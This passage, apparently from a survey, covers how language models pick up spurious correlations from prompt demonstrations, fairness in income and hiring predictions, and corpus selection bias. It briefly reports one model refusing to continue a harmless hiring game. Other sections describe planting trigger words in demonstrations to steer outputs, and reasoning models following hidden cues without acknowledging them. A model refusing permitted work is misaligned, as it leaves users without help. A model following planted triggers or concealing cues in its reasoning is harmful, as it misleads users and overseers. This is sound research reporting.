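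*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) made this comparison with newer models of 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In two tasks, whose answers were the name of a sport or a person, the prompts differed only in whether the demonstrations came from an ambiguous pool or from one that identified the intended rule. Both models were more accurate with the identifying demonstrations, and the advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. Some errors after an ambiguous prompt are therefore due to missing information that better demonstrations can supply.

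### Planted triggers and model size

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a trigger unrelated to the task to demonstrations with one label, such as "positive". The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label. The answer words made the intended task clear, so a model that followed the trigger was taking a shortcut.

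On one set of film reviews, adding the word trigger cut GPT2-large's accuracy from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Control experiments ruled out the possibility that the trigger simply made the text harder to understand. The large losses appeared only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test examples. Adding it to only one of them changed accuracy by a few points at most in nearly every case.

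Other experiments varied the prompt. A trigger in just one of eight demonstrations caused a large drop. Triggers at the end of the text did more harm than triggers at random positions, and choosing the demonstrations that worked best on ordinary reviews did not help. A literary style, such as Shakespearean English, could also act as a trigger. Style triggers matter more in practice than meaningless sentences, because real prompts might contain examples whose style happens to correlate with the label.

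Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. The table shows their average results for four sizes of OPT, a family of language models. The classification results cover three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts. In the extraction tasks, the model had to copy a film director's name or a departure date from a text, and symbols or words around the answer served as triggers.

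| Parameters | Accuracy without triggers, classification | Loss from word trigger | Loss from sentence trigger | Loss in extraction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points | 5.5 points |

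The largest model lost about twice as much accuracy as the others with the word trigger. Size made little difference with the sentence trigger, and larger models mostly did better in the extraction tasks. Tang and colleagues also compared the smallest GPT-2 model with a larger one, which lost far more accuracy with the word trigger. But the smaller model was only about 50% accurate on ordinary reviews. It had not learned the task from the demonstrations, so its small losses do not show that it was robust.

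*DecodingTrust*, which evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found a clearer difference between models. Its researchers took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the meaningless word "cf" into eight of them and changed the labels of those eight to "positive". GPT-4 then labelled 89% of test reviews containing "cf" as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. On reviews without "cf", GPT-4 was 95% accurate and GPT-3.5 was 87% accurate.

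However, the real sentiment of those 16 reviews was always negative, so only the trigger could explain why the labels differed. In that sense, GPT-4 followed its demonstrations better than GPT-3.5 did. When the researchers instead started from a random mixture of positive and negative reviews, real sentiment explained most of the labels, and the rate of planted answers fell to 11% for GPT-4 and 17% for GPT-3.5.

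Song and colleagues report an explanation that fits these results. Larger models are better at learning a new relation between inputs and labels from a prompt, so sound demonstrations improve their performance more and misleading ones can reduce it more. If so, the effect of model size should depend on how strongly the demonstrations support the spurious rule and on whether the model has a good alternative.

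### Grammar and topic as spurious features

The meaningless word "cf" rarely appears in real prompts. *DecodingTrust* also tested natural patterns with HANS, the set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Each prompt contained eight HANS pairs of one grammatical type, all with the same answer, and eight ordinary pairs with the other answer. All 2,000 test pairs were of that grammatical type, and the first sentence implied the second in half of them. A model that used the grammatical type to predict the answer would be right half the time.

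The skew did not always reduce accuracy. On sentence pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "next to the professors", GPT-4 was 96% accurate without demonstrations and 100% accurate after demonstrations in which the first sentence of such a pair never implied the second. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. GPT-4 may have treated the demonstrations as examples of a grammatical point rather than as evidence that one answer was always right.

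GPT-4 failed on clauses that depend on a verb. "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted, although it would if "knew" replaced "believed". After eight demonstrations in which the answer was "not implied", GPT-4's accuracy was 51%, with a 98-point gap between the two kinds of pair because it gave nearly every pair the same answer. But with no demonstrations it was only 58% accurate, with a gap of 84 points, so the skewed prompt probably explains only part of the failure. Overall, the skewed HANS prompts misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were simply easier to mislead.

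Topics can be spurious features too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied concepts such as food, which a review can mention in many words. In their Yelp data, most reviews that mention food are positive. A model that learns this link could label a complaint about a steak too favourably, even if the word "steak" never appeared in its examples.

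To measure reliance on a concept *c*, they compared accuracy on reviews with and without it. For positive and negative labels, the measure is

$$\text{Bias}_c = \big(A_{+,c} - A_{+,\text{no } c}\big) - \big(A_{-,c} - A_{-,\text{no } c}\big)$$

where *A* is accuracy on positive (+) or negative (−) reviews. If mentioning food raised accuracy on positive reviews from 95% to 98% and lowered it on negative ones from 94% to 90%, the bias would be 3 − (−4) = 7 points. A bias near zero suggests that the concept makes little difference.

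Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight demonstrations. In the skewed prompts, the four that mentioned the concept had one label and the four that did not had the other. In the balanced prompts, each set of four was evenly split. These are some of the results, averaged over three choices of demonstrations:

| Concept and source | Label of skewed demonstrations with the concept | Bias with balanced prompt | Bias with skewed prompt |
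|---|---|---|---|
| Food, CeBaB restaurant reviews | Positive | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Food, Yelp | Positive | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Music, IMDb | Positive | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Size, Amazon shoe reviews | Negative | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Style, Amazon shoe reviews | Positive | 11.6 | 12.6 |

In the sentiment tests, the bias moved in the direction of the skew for most of the 12 concepts, but always by less than four points. For food on Yelp, it fell. The tests used only three choices of demonstrations, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The bias for style was already large with a balanced prompt, so the skew in the demonstrations cannot explain it. It may come from pretraining, or positive reviews that mention style may be easier to classify.

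Retraining on skewed data had a much stronger effect in the same study. When every training review that mentioned food was positive, the bias of DistilBERT, a small language model, rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points on the CeBaB reviews. The models differ, so these results don't cleanly compare prompting with training. Still, Zhou and colleagues plausibly suggest that a few demonstrations seldom create a strong link between a broad concept and a label. Tang and colleagues found that a few are enough when the feature is an identical sentence in a fixed place.

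### The most common label

A prompt can also be skewed without a spurious feature. Si and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zihao Zhao and colleagues on majority-label bias, the tendency of a model to repeat the most common label in its demonstrations. If 12 of 16 reviews are positive, the model becomes more likely to call the next one positive, whatever it contains. Models also tend to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt.

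The preference for the common label would be reasonable if the demonstrations were a random sample of the cases the model will classify. With 12 positive and 4 negative examples, the prior odds in Bayes' theorem would then be three to one in favour of "positive", before the model takes the new review into account. But people usually choose demonstrations to illustrate a task, and the mix then carries no information about how common each label is.

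If a prompt has more examples of the label linked to a trigger, the model may choose that label because of the trigger or because the label is more common in the prompt. Si and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of examples for each label, shuffled them and applied Zhao and colleagues' correction. This correction estimates how much a prompt favours each label when the input has no content, then adjusts the model's answers to compensate.

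Labelled examples can strengthen a preference that a model already has. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell "sensing" learners from "intuitive" ones by reading their conversations with an AI. With examples in the prompt, it labelled 112 of 114 sensing learners correctly but none of the 39 intuitive ones, for an overall accuracy of 73%. The model already favoured "sensing" without examples, so the result does not show that an uneven mix of examples caused the bias.

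### Training a model to learn from skewed examples

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training can produce a model that ignores spurious features in its prompt. The researchers trained an 80-million-parameter network from scratch rather than prompting an existing language model. The training data were mainly sequences of images from Waterbirds, with each image represented by a list of numbers and followed by its label.

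The usual method failed in two ways. Because every sequence came from the same task, the network stored the difference between waterbirds and landbirds in its weights and did not use the examples it was given. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 examples as with two. The network also relied on the background, because background and bird type were correlated both in the examples and in the images it had to classify.

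Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes:

1. They shuffled the order of the numbers that represent an image, using a new order for each sequence. The network could no longer memorise one rule for all sequences and had to work out the rule from the examples.
2. After each labelled example, they inserted a test image drawn equally from the four combinations of bird and background. The examples remained skewed, but a network that used the background would now get half of these test images wrong. The network could not use one test image to help classify another.

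The resulting network did better on Waterbirds than networks trained the standard way and, at almost every prompt length, better than those trained with the method that focuses on the worst cell. But it had mostly just learned to ignore the backgrounds in Waterbirds. In a version of the dataset with a much stronger background signal, it scored 100% in the majority cells and 0% in the minority cells. When it had to identify the background instead, with the bird as the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%.

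Training on many artificial tasks with different spurious features helped. A network trained this way on other animal photographs did well on new species and on ordinary Waterbirds, but still failed completely on the version of Waterbirds with the strong background signal. The method also requires knowing the spurious feature of every training example. It shows that a network can be trained to handle skewed examples, but it is unclear whether this would work in a large language model.

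### Reasoning models and other recent tests

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice a misleading pattern. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three early reasoning models with a planted feature much like Tang and colleagues'. In the demonstrations, a black square marked the correct option of each multiple-choice question. In the final question, the square stood next to an option that could be wrong.

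The reasoning models still followed such cues, typically switching to the suggested answer in 10% to 30% of questions, compared with 1% to 5% from ordinary variation. This range covers the different kinds of cue in the study, including a professor's opinion. When the black square changed an answer, the written reasoning acknowledged its influence in 17% of cases for the Qwen model, 25% for DeepSeek R1 and 35% for Gemini. The highest rate for a non-reasoning model was 3%.

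Some of that reasoning shows why it can be hard to tell whether a model is using a shortcut or interpreting an ambiguous prompt. Gemini calculated one answer but chose another because its reasoning treated the square as a sign that the user wanted the marked option. The questions had correct answers, so this was a failure by the test of removing the hint, but it was also a fairly sensible interpretation of a strange prompt. In most cases where the square changed the answer, the reasoning included no such explanation, so we can't tell from it whether the model interpreted the square in a similar way.

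Reasoning models also do not always give demonstrations more weight than what they learned in training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models had to count the legs of animals in altered pictures. Demonstrations raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, by only 1.7 points, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. A model that is less affected by misleading prompts may therefore also benefit less from helpful ones.

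Recent models also prefer some features over others that fit the examples equally well. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) gave Claude, GPT and Gemini models examples that fitted both a rule about shape and a rule about colour. The models favoured shape overall, but in written descriptions they leaned towards whichever feature came first.

Representative examples in a prompt can correct a model's reliance on weak features. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, had models predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and to predict less accurately. When the prompt included 8 or 16 real students and their grades, every model's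 error fell, and longer reasoning had little effect on the error of any model except o3-mini. Unlike examples with planted features, these were a random sample, so they had the same correlations as the test cases.

The size effect does not always hold. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, within a family of reasoning models, larger ones kept their original answers more often when given a misleading cue. Those cues were hints about a question, not skewed demonstrations, so the finding does not directly contradict Tang and colleagues. A direct test would prompt several sizes of one current model with demonstrations containing the same trigger and an instruction that states the task clearly.

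## Prompt experiments with unbalanced examples of groups

The words, symbols and topics planted in those prompts had little to do with people. When the demonstrations describe people, their sex or race can be the feature that correlates with the label. A prompt with a few dozen past decisions is then a very small version of the hiring archive, with its own cells and base-rate gap.

### Income predictions from skewed examples

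*DecodingTrust* tested this with Adult, a set of American census records often used to study fairness. Each record gives 14 facts about a person, such as age, education, occupation, marital status and sex, and the task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers turned the records into text and put 32 of them, the most the models could take, into the prompt with their answers. They then asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make the same prediction for 200 other people.

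The three sets of demonstrations had base-rate gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a gap of 1, every man was a high earner and no woman was. The test set always had a gap of 0. The first row of the table comes from a test with a gap of 0 and no demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5: demographic parity difference | GPT-3.5: equalized odds difference | GPT-4: demographic parity difference | GPT-4: equalized odds difference |
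|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gap of 0 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gap of 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gap of 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Raising the gap from 0 to 1 nearly tripled GPT-4's demographic parity difference and more than tripled GPT-3.5's, but a gap of 0.5 had almost no effect. At 0.5, the prompt still contains exceptions to the rule that men are high earners and women are not. If half of the 32 people were women and half were high earners, there would be eight exceptions. At a gap of 1, the rule fits every demonstration, and the wording of the question is the only sign that the model should consider anything else.

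Even with the fully skewed demonstrations, GPT-3.5 had a smaller demographic parity difference than with no demonstrations. For that model, having labelled examples seems to have mattered at least as much as having balanced ones.

The three sets of demonstrations seem to have differed in more than their base-rate gaps. As the gap grew from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 72.0% to 79.0% for GPT-4. Relying on sex cannot have improved accuracy, because sex carried no information about income in the test set. Some sets probably contained more informative examples than others. The test was also small. If half of the 200 people were women, GPT-3.5's increase of about 0.09 amounts to roughly nine people. The result for GPT-4 is firmer, but repeating the test with many random sets at each gap would give a better estimate of the effect.

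### How the test set's own gap affects the results

In a second experiment, *DecodingTrust* tested whether balanced demonstrations make predictions fairer. The prompts contained 0, 16 or 32 demonstrations with a gap of 0, and the stated gap of the test set was 0.5. GPT-4's demographic parity difference fell from 0.71 with no demonstrations to 0.38 with 16, while its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0%.

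These figures mean something different from those in the first experiment. As in the hiring archive, a model that makes no mistakes has a demographic parity difference equal to the base-rate gap in the test data. That gap was 0 in the first experiment, so the whole disparity came from the models' mistakes. In the second experiment, part of the disparity would remain even if every prediction were correct, and treating men and women more alike can lower a model's accuracy.

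There is also a problem with the comparison itself, because the figures without demonstrations seem to come from a different test set. For GPT-3.5 they are an accuracy of 73.0% and a demographic parity difference of 0.46, exactly what *DecodingTrust* reports elsewhere for a test set with a gap of 1. In such a set every man is a high earner and no woman is. If *m* and *w* are the shares of men and women whom the model calls high earners, and the set has equal numbers of each, then

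$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{m + (1 - w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - w}{2}$$

where *m* − *w* is the demographic parity difference if the model favours men. A difference of 0.46 gives 73.0%, and GPT-4's 0.71 gives 85.5%, so both published accuracies match. The results with demonstrations do not fit the formula: GPT-4's 0.38 would give 69%, not 78.0%.

The benefit is much smaller when the results being compared come from test sets with the same gap. At a gap of 0.5, GPT-3.5's demographic parity difference was 0.31 without demonstrations, 0.25 with 16 and 0.19 with 32, while its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.5% and then 63.5%. GPT-4's difference without demonstrations at this gap can be estimated from its results at gaps of 0 (0.21) and 1 (0.71). If half of each test set were high earners, the difference should rise linearly with the gap, reaching about 0.46 at 0.5. (The same calculation for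 GPT-3.5 gives 0.315, close to the measured 0.31.) Sixteen balanced demonstrations therefore probably lowered GPT-4's difference from about 0.46 to 0.38, a quarter of the published reduction, and 32 lowered it to 0.30.

The equalized odds difference is a better guide here because, apart from sampling noise, it does not depend on the test set's gap. For GPT-4 it was 0.26 without demonstrations, 0.27 with 16 balanced demonstrations and 0.13 with 32, so by this measure only the larger set reduced the disparity.

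### Choosing demonstrations from the smaller group

A developer could go beyond balance and fill the prompt with examples from the group that the data underrepresents. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested this on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used Adult, in which women are the smaller group, and a set of Taiwanese credit-card records. These are GPT-3.5's results on Adult, averaged over five random choices of demonstrations:

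| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Half women, half high earners | 73.1% | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Women only, half high earners | 73.3% | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| Women only, all low earners | 72.3% | 0.156 | 0.191 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should favour the smaller group. Their table supports this only weakly, because balanced demonstrations had already produced most of the improvement. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 512 people, with 128 in each combination of sex and income. If so, moving from balanced to women-only demonstrations changed the demographic parity difference by the equivalent of three people out of 256, and the equalized odds difference by less than one person.

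A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the sex of the people in the prompt matters, because it changed their labelled sex and kept their incomes the same. Hu and colleagues took a set of women, half of them high earners, and relabelled them all as men. GPT-3.5's demographic parity difference rose from 0.145 to 0.227 and its equalized odds difference from 0.164 to 0.266. Relabelling a set of men as women lowered the demographic parity difference from 0.203 to 0.168 and the equalized odds difference from 0.258 to 0.211. The size of the effect is uncertain because they used only one random choice of demonstrations.

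When the women in the demonstrations were changed to men, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes more often both for men who were high earners (up 5.5 percentage points) and for men who were not (up 4.7 points). Changing the men to women likewise raised both rates for women. These results suggest that demonstrations in which half the people are high earners make the model more likely to predict a high income for whichever sex they show. The model starts out predicting too few high incomes for women, so examples of women narrow the gap. If a model already favoured the smaller group, showing it examples of that group might widen the gap.

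Changing the income labels produced a result that is harder to explain. After the researchers marked all the women in the prompt as high earners, GPT-3.5 recognised only 47% of the high earners in the test, down from 68%. Majority-label bias would have raised that share. When they made the same change to the set of men, the effect on fairness depended on the measure. The demographic parity difference improved from 0.203 to 0.160, but the ratio between women's and men's rates worsened from 0.51 to 0.43. Both rates had fallen, so the absolute gap shrank even though women did relatively worse.

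Hu and colleagues also built a method to choose the demonstrations. It divides the training records into clusters of similar people and takes a varied pool of candidates from them. It then tries different sets of candidates on the language model, scores each candidate by how well the model performs, and makes high-scoring candidates more likely to appear in the next round. They report that the method improved fairness under almost every mix of the groups, and that favouring the smaller group still worked best. Unlike simply balancing the prompt, the method needs a supply of labelled records and repeated calls to the model.

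### A wider test of selection methods

Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, covered more ground, with 12 models and three text tasks. The models had to identify toxic posts about different racial groups, infer people's occupations from their biographies, and judge the mood of tweets in African American or standard American English. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, the researchers compared five ways of choosing them:

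- at random;
- by similarity to the text that the model has to classify;
- for variety, with one example from each of ten clusters;
- from the same demographic group as the person in the test case;
- in equal numbers from each group.

They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate. The first three columns of results give the average for all 12 models, in percentage points. The last column gives the average for only the four models that beat random guessing on toxic posts with every kind of prompt: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, Flan-UL2 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

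| Demonstrations | Occupations | Mood of tweets | Toxic posts | Toxic posts, four capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| Random | 11.8 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| Similar | 9.2 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| Varied | 11.6 | 3.3 | 22.7 | 29.2 |
| Same group | 10.8 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 14.9 |
| Equal numbers | 10.4 | 3.2 | 17.8 | 19.5 |

Adding random demonstrations improved performance in about 70% of cases but made fairness worse in about 60%. Part of this decline in fairness is only apparent, because a model that fails everybody has no gap between groups. One small model, Alpaca-7B, scored 2.3 out of 100 on occupations without demonstrations and 82.1 with them, so the lack of a gap without demonstrations was not evidence of fairness. Aguirre and colleagues disregard the fairness of models that do worse than guessing, but include these models in their averages. Poor performance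 without demonstrations does not explain the whole decline, since random demonstrations also widened the gap on toxic posts for the four capable models, from 16.3 to 22.7 points.

Choosing equal numbers of examples from each group gave smaller gaps than random selection on two of the three tasks, and a slightly larger gap on the third. Aguirre and colleagues describe same-group selection as the worst method overall for both performance and fairness. It was the worst for fairness on the tweets, but it left the smallest gap in the table for the four capable models on toxic posts. Results from four models on one task are too few to recommend same-group selection, or to support a general claim that any one method works best. The researchers found no method that consistently improved both performance and fairness.

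Combining same-group selection with variety worked better, often improving both performance and fairness. Combining it with similarity often made performance drastically worse, even though about 80% of the examples chosen for similarity already came from the same group. Stating each person's group in the prompt also had mixed effects. In one case it raised Alpaca-13B's score on occupations from 2 to 80, but the gap between men and women grew from 0 to 19 points.

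The two studies reached different results on whether demonstrations help. Balanced demonstrations made GPT-3.5 both fairer and more accurate on Adult, whereas ordinary demonstrations more often made models less fair on the text tasks. The starting points differed. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 recognised only 45% of the high earners in Adult, and its mistakes fell mostly on women, so demonstrations could improve both fairness and accuracy considerably. The studies also measured fairness differently, and the largest gap among several racial groups will usually exceed the gap between two sexes, even when all the differences are due to chance.

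Same-group selection and women-only prompts both use group membership, but they are different treatments. Hu and colleagues gave the model the same examples of women whether it was judging a man or a woman. Aguirre and colleagues gave it examples of men when it was judging a man's biography and examples of women when it was judging a woman's, so two people with identical careers could get different answers because their prompts differed. A developer cannot assume that results for one approach will carry over to the other.

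### A prompt filled by the model's own decisions

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the examples. When a model makes a series of decisions and sees how each one turned out, its own choices determine which examples appear in its prompt, so its early choices limit what it can learn later. A manager who never hires from a group again after one bad experience gets no evidence that the first impression was wrong. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) proposed that human stereotypes can arise this way. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a hiring game designed for people.

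The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an invented city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, there is one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The model knows nothing about the applicants except their group. It picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, though the model is not told this. The expected score is therefore 36 points whichever applicants the model picks.

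The 20 jobs fall into four classes by how competent and warm people expect their holders to be. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, lawyers and bankers high on competence only, childcare aides and waiters high on warmth only, and janitors and refuse collectors low on both.

*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, describes the start of a run that Wu and colleagues use as an example. The model hires an Aima teacher, who fails. It guesses that the Aima may be better suited to physical work and hires one as a refuse collector, who succeeds. For the next vacancy, a doctor, it chooses a Reku. The table adds invented rounds to this run, in which the model hires from a group that has succeeded in a similar job or, if there is none, from a group it has not yet hired.

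| Round | Vacancy | Group hired | Result | What the model could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Aima | Failure | Aima may be bad at skilled caring work |
| 2 | Refuse collector | Aima | Success | Aima suit manual work |
| 3 | Doctor | Reku | Success | Reku suit skilled caring work |
| 4 | Lawyer | Tufa | Success | Tufa suit business and law |
| 5 | Waiter | Weki | Success | Weki suit service work |
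| 6 | Janitor | Aima | Success | Confirms round 2 |
| 7 | Banker | Tufa | Success | Confirms round 4 |
| 8 | Professor | Reku | Success | Confirms round 3 |

By round 5 each group has its own kind of work, and every later success seems to confirm the arrangement. Members of any other group would have been just as likely to succeed, but the model never tries them. The teacher in round 1 had a 90% chance of succeeding, and if that had happened, the Aima would have become the city's doctors and professors.

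Wu and colleagues measure this sorting with a stratification index. For each group *g* in a run *r*, let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the share of its hires that went to job class *j*. The entropy of these shares, and the index, are

$$H(p_{g,r}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad \text{SI} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\,2 - \mathbb{E}_g[H(p_{g,r})]\,\big]$$

Entropy is 2 for a group spread evenly over the four classes and 0 for a group confined to one class. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). If the invented run continued in the same way for all 40 rounds, with ten vacancies in each class, its index would be about 1.9.

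Fair random choices give an index of 0.25 rather than 0, because a group's hires will rarely be spread evenly when there are only about ten of them. The human baseline, from 200 American online workers, was 0.84. The newest model from each developer averaged 1.39 over 30 runs per setting, which matches Tech Brew's report that the models scored 65% higher than people. Scores ranged from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5-72B, when it wrote out its reasoning, to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the version published in July 2026 covers 15 models and that o3 is still the most extreme.

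### New stereotypes and old ones

Invented names should rule out stereotypes from pretraining, and two checks mostly support this. The jobs a group received varied between runs about as much for models as for people. Wu and colleagues also asked each model to fill single vacancies, with no history in the prompt, and combined 400 decisions for each setting. The resulting indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which they say is well below the random baseline.

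The baseline of 0.25 is too high for that comparison because it applies to runs of 40 decisions. Over 400 decisions, independent random choices would give about 0.02. Most models therefore began with a slight leaning, and Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning, had a larger one (0.23). Its sorting in the full game also varied least between runs, so part of its very high index of 1.79 may not come from feedback.

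With real groups, the models mostly assigned jobs according to existing stereotypes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs stereotypically linked to each, the indices for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 1.21 and 1.52. The groups tended to end up in the same jobs in every run, and feedback from random successes had much less influence on the assignments.

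### Why newer models sort more

Within each model family, newer and larger models had higher indices. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they stop choosing at random sooner. The models that sorted most also tended to do best on a standard bias test that uses single questions, which cannot detect a prejudice that forms over many rounds.

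A low index does not necessarily indicate fairness, however. A consultant who gave every job to the Tufa would score 0, because the Tufa would be spread evenly over the job classes and nobody else would be hired. Claude 3 Haiku's index was at most about 0.22, no higher than the random baseline. It may have treated the groups alike, favoured one of them throughout or ignored the feedback. Like the smallest GPT-2 model in the trigger experiments, weak models may look better here because they learn less from their prompts.

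Every choice in the original game has the same chance of success, so sorting does not reduce success. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% across the classes. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds (26.2%).

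The 40-round result counts less against the models than it might seem, because even a consultant who gave every group equal turns would see only two or three results for each group in each class. Picking the group with the best record would then be right only about a third of the time. After 80 rounds the same method would be right about 39% of the time. The models fell well short of that, and had formed firm habits without finding out which group was best.

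### Attempts to reduce the sorting

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested and left the fourth with an index of 0.91. Asking the models to write out their reasoning usually lowered the index, but often by too little to rule out chance. The effect also does not depend on jobs or points. The average index was 1.13 when the task was to settle refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when it was to assign conscripts to military branches.

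When the success rate is high, a model gains little by trying other groups, because the first one it tries usually succeeds. Lowering the rate to 10% for everyone reduced the sorting, most when models wrote out their reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with reasoning and 1.23 without. But when the rates varied by job, based on GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do each one, GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

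Adding information about the applicants also helped, which matters because real applicants are described by more than their group. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered the average index by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. All these details were assigned at random and did not affect success, so the models were partly replacing one spurious feature with others, and they relied more on those that seemed relevant.

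Telling the model to be fair, telling it that the city valued diversity and reminding it of its own values worked only in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the reminder. By far the most effective change was a bonus for variety. Each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + *k*) points, where *k* was the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini had a lower index than both the random baseline and people offered the same bonus.

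The bonus's success is less surprising than it seems, because it rewards almost exactly what the index measures. With ten vacancies in each class, a model would earn about 12 bonus points in a fully sorted city and about 27 in an evenly mixed one. It could expect the same 36 points from successful hires in both. A model that maximised its points would therefore mix the groups without having learned anything about them. Wu and colleagues also found that when each group really was suited to a different class of job, the bonus led models to make fewer successful hires. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before choosing the bonus, and could not learn this from a model that had stopped trying the alternatives.

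## Tests of language models given no examples

When a prompt contains no examples, a model's unequal treatment of people must come from its training or from the question itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given no examples, predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. Both models had gone through post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers have to examine the training text as well as the answers to trace an unfair answer to a correlation in that text, and few developers publish it.

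### Correlations in the training text

A corpus can link two things that are unrelated in the world, because writers choose whom to write about. Suppose that a country had as many girls as boys in both 1850 and 2000, but that an encyclopedia covers nine men for every woman born in 1850 and three for every woman born in 2000. In the population, birth year does not predict sex. Among the biographies, the chance that the subject is a woman rises from 10% to 25%. If *G* is gender, *W* is the year and *S* = 1 means that the encyclopedia includes the person, then

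$$P(G \mid W) = P(G), \quad \text{but} \quad P(G \mid W, S = 1) \neq P(G \mid S = 1)$$

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Both models were trained to fill in missing words, partly on text from Wikipedia. McMilin gave them sentences such as "In Mali, ___ will be an adult", which don't indicate the person's gender, and added up the probabilities of the gendered words among each model's top five guesses. The test used more than 700 sentences for each type of feature, with years ranging from 1801 to 2011.

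Female words became more probable as the year got later, with a correlation above 0.75 in both models. The correlation was similar in models that McMilin had trained specifically to predict gendered words in Wikipedia biographies. Female words were also more probable with countries that rank higher for gender equality, though this link seemed slightly weaker.

McMilin inferred the selection process from a causal diagram and did not count the pronouns in the pretraining text. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa provides some indirect evidence. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, while BERT's did not. When the sentences contained the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters, the link with gender was five to ten times as strong in RoBERTa as in BERT. But RoBERTa also had more training data of other kinds, and some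 forum names are themselves associated with one sex.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, did count words in the corpus. They used The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, and two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, whose developers had pretrained them on nothing else. The method had three steps:

1. For 89 diseases, they counted how often the disease's name appeared near words for each of six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories. "Near" meant within a window of 50 to 250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
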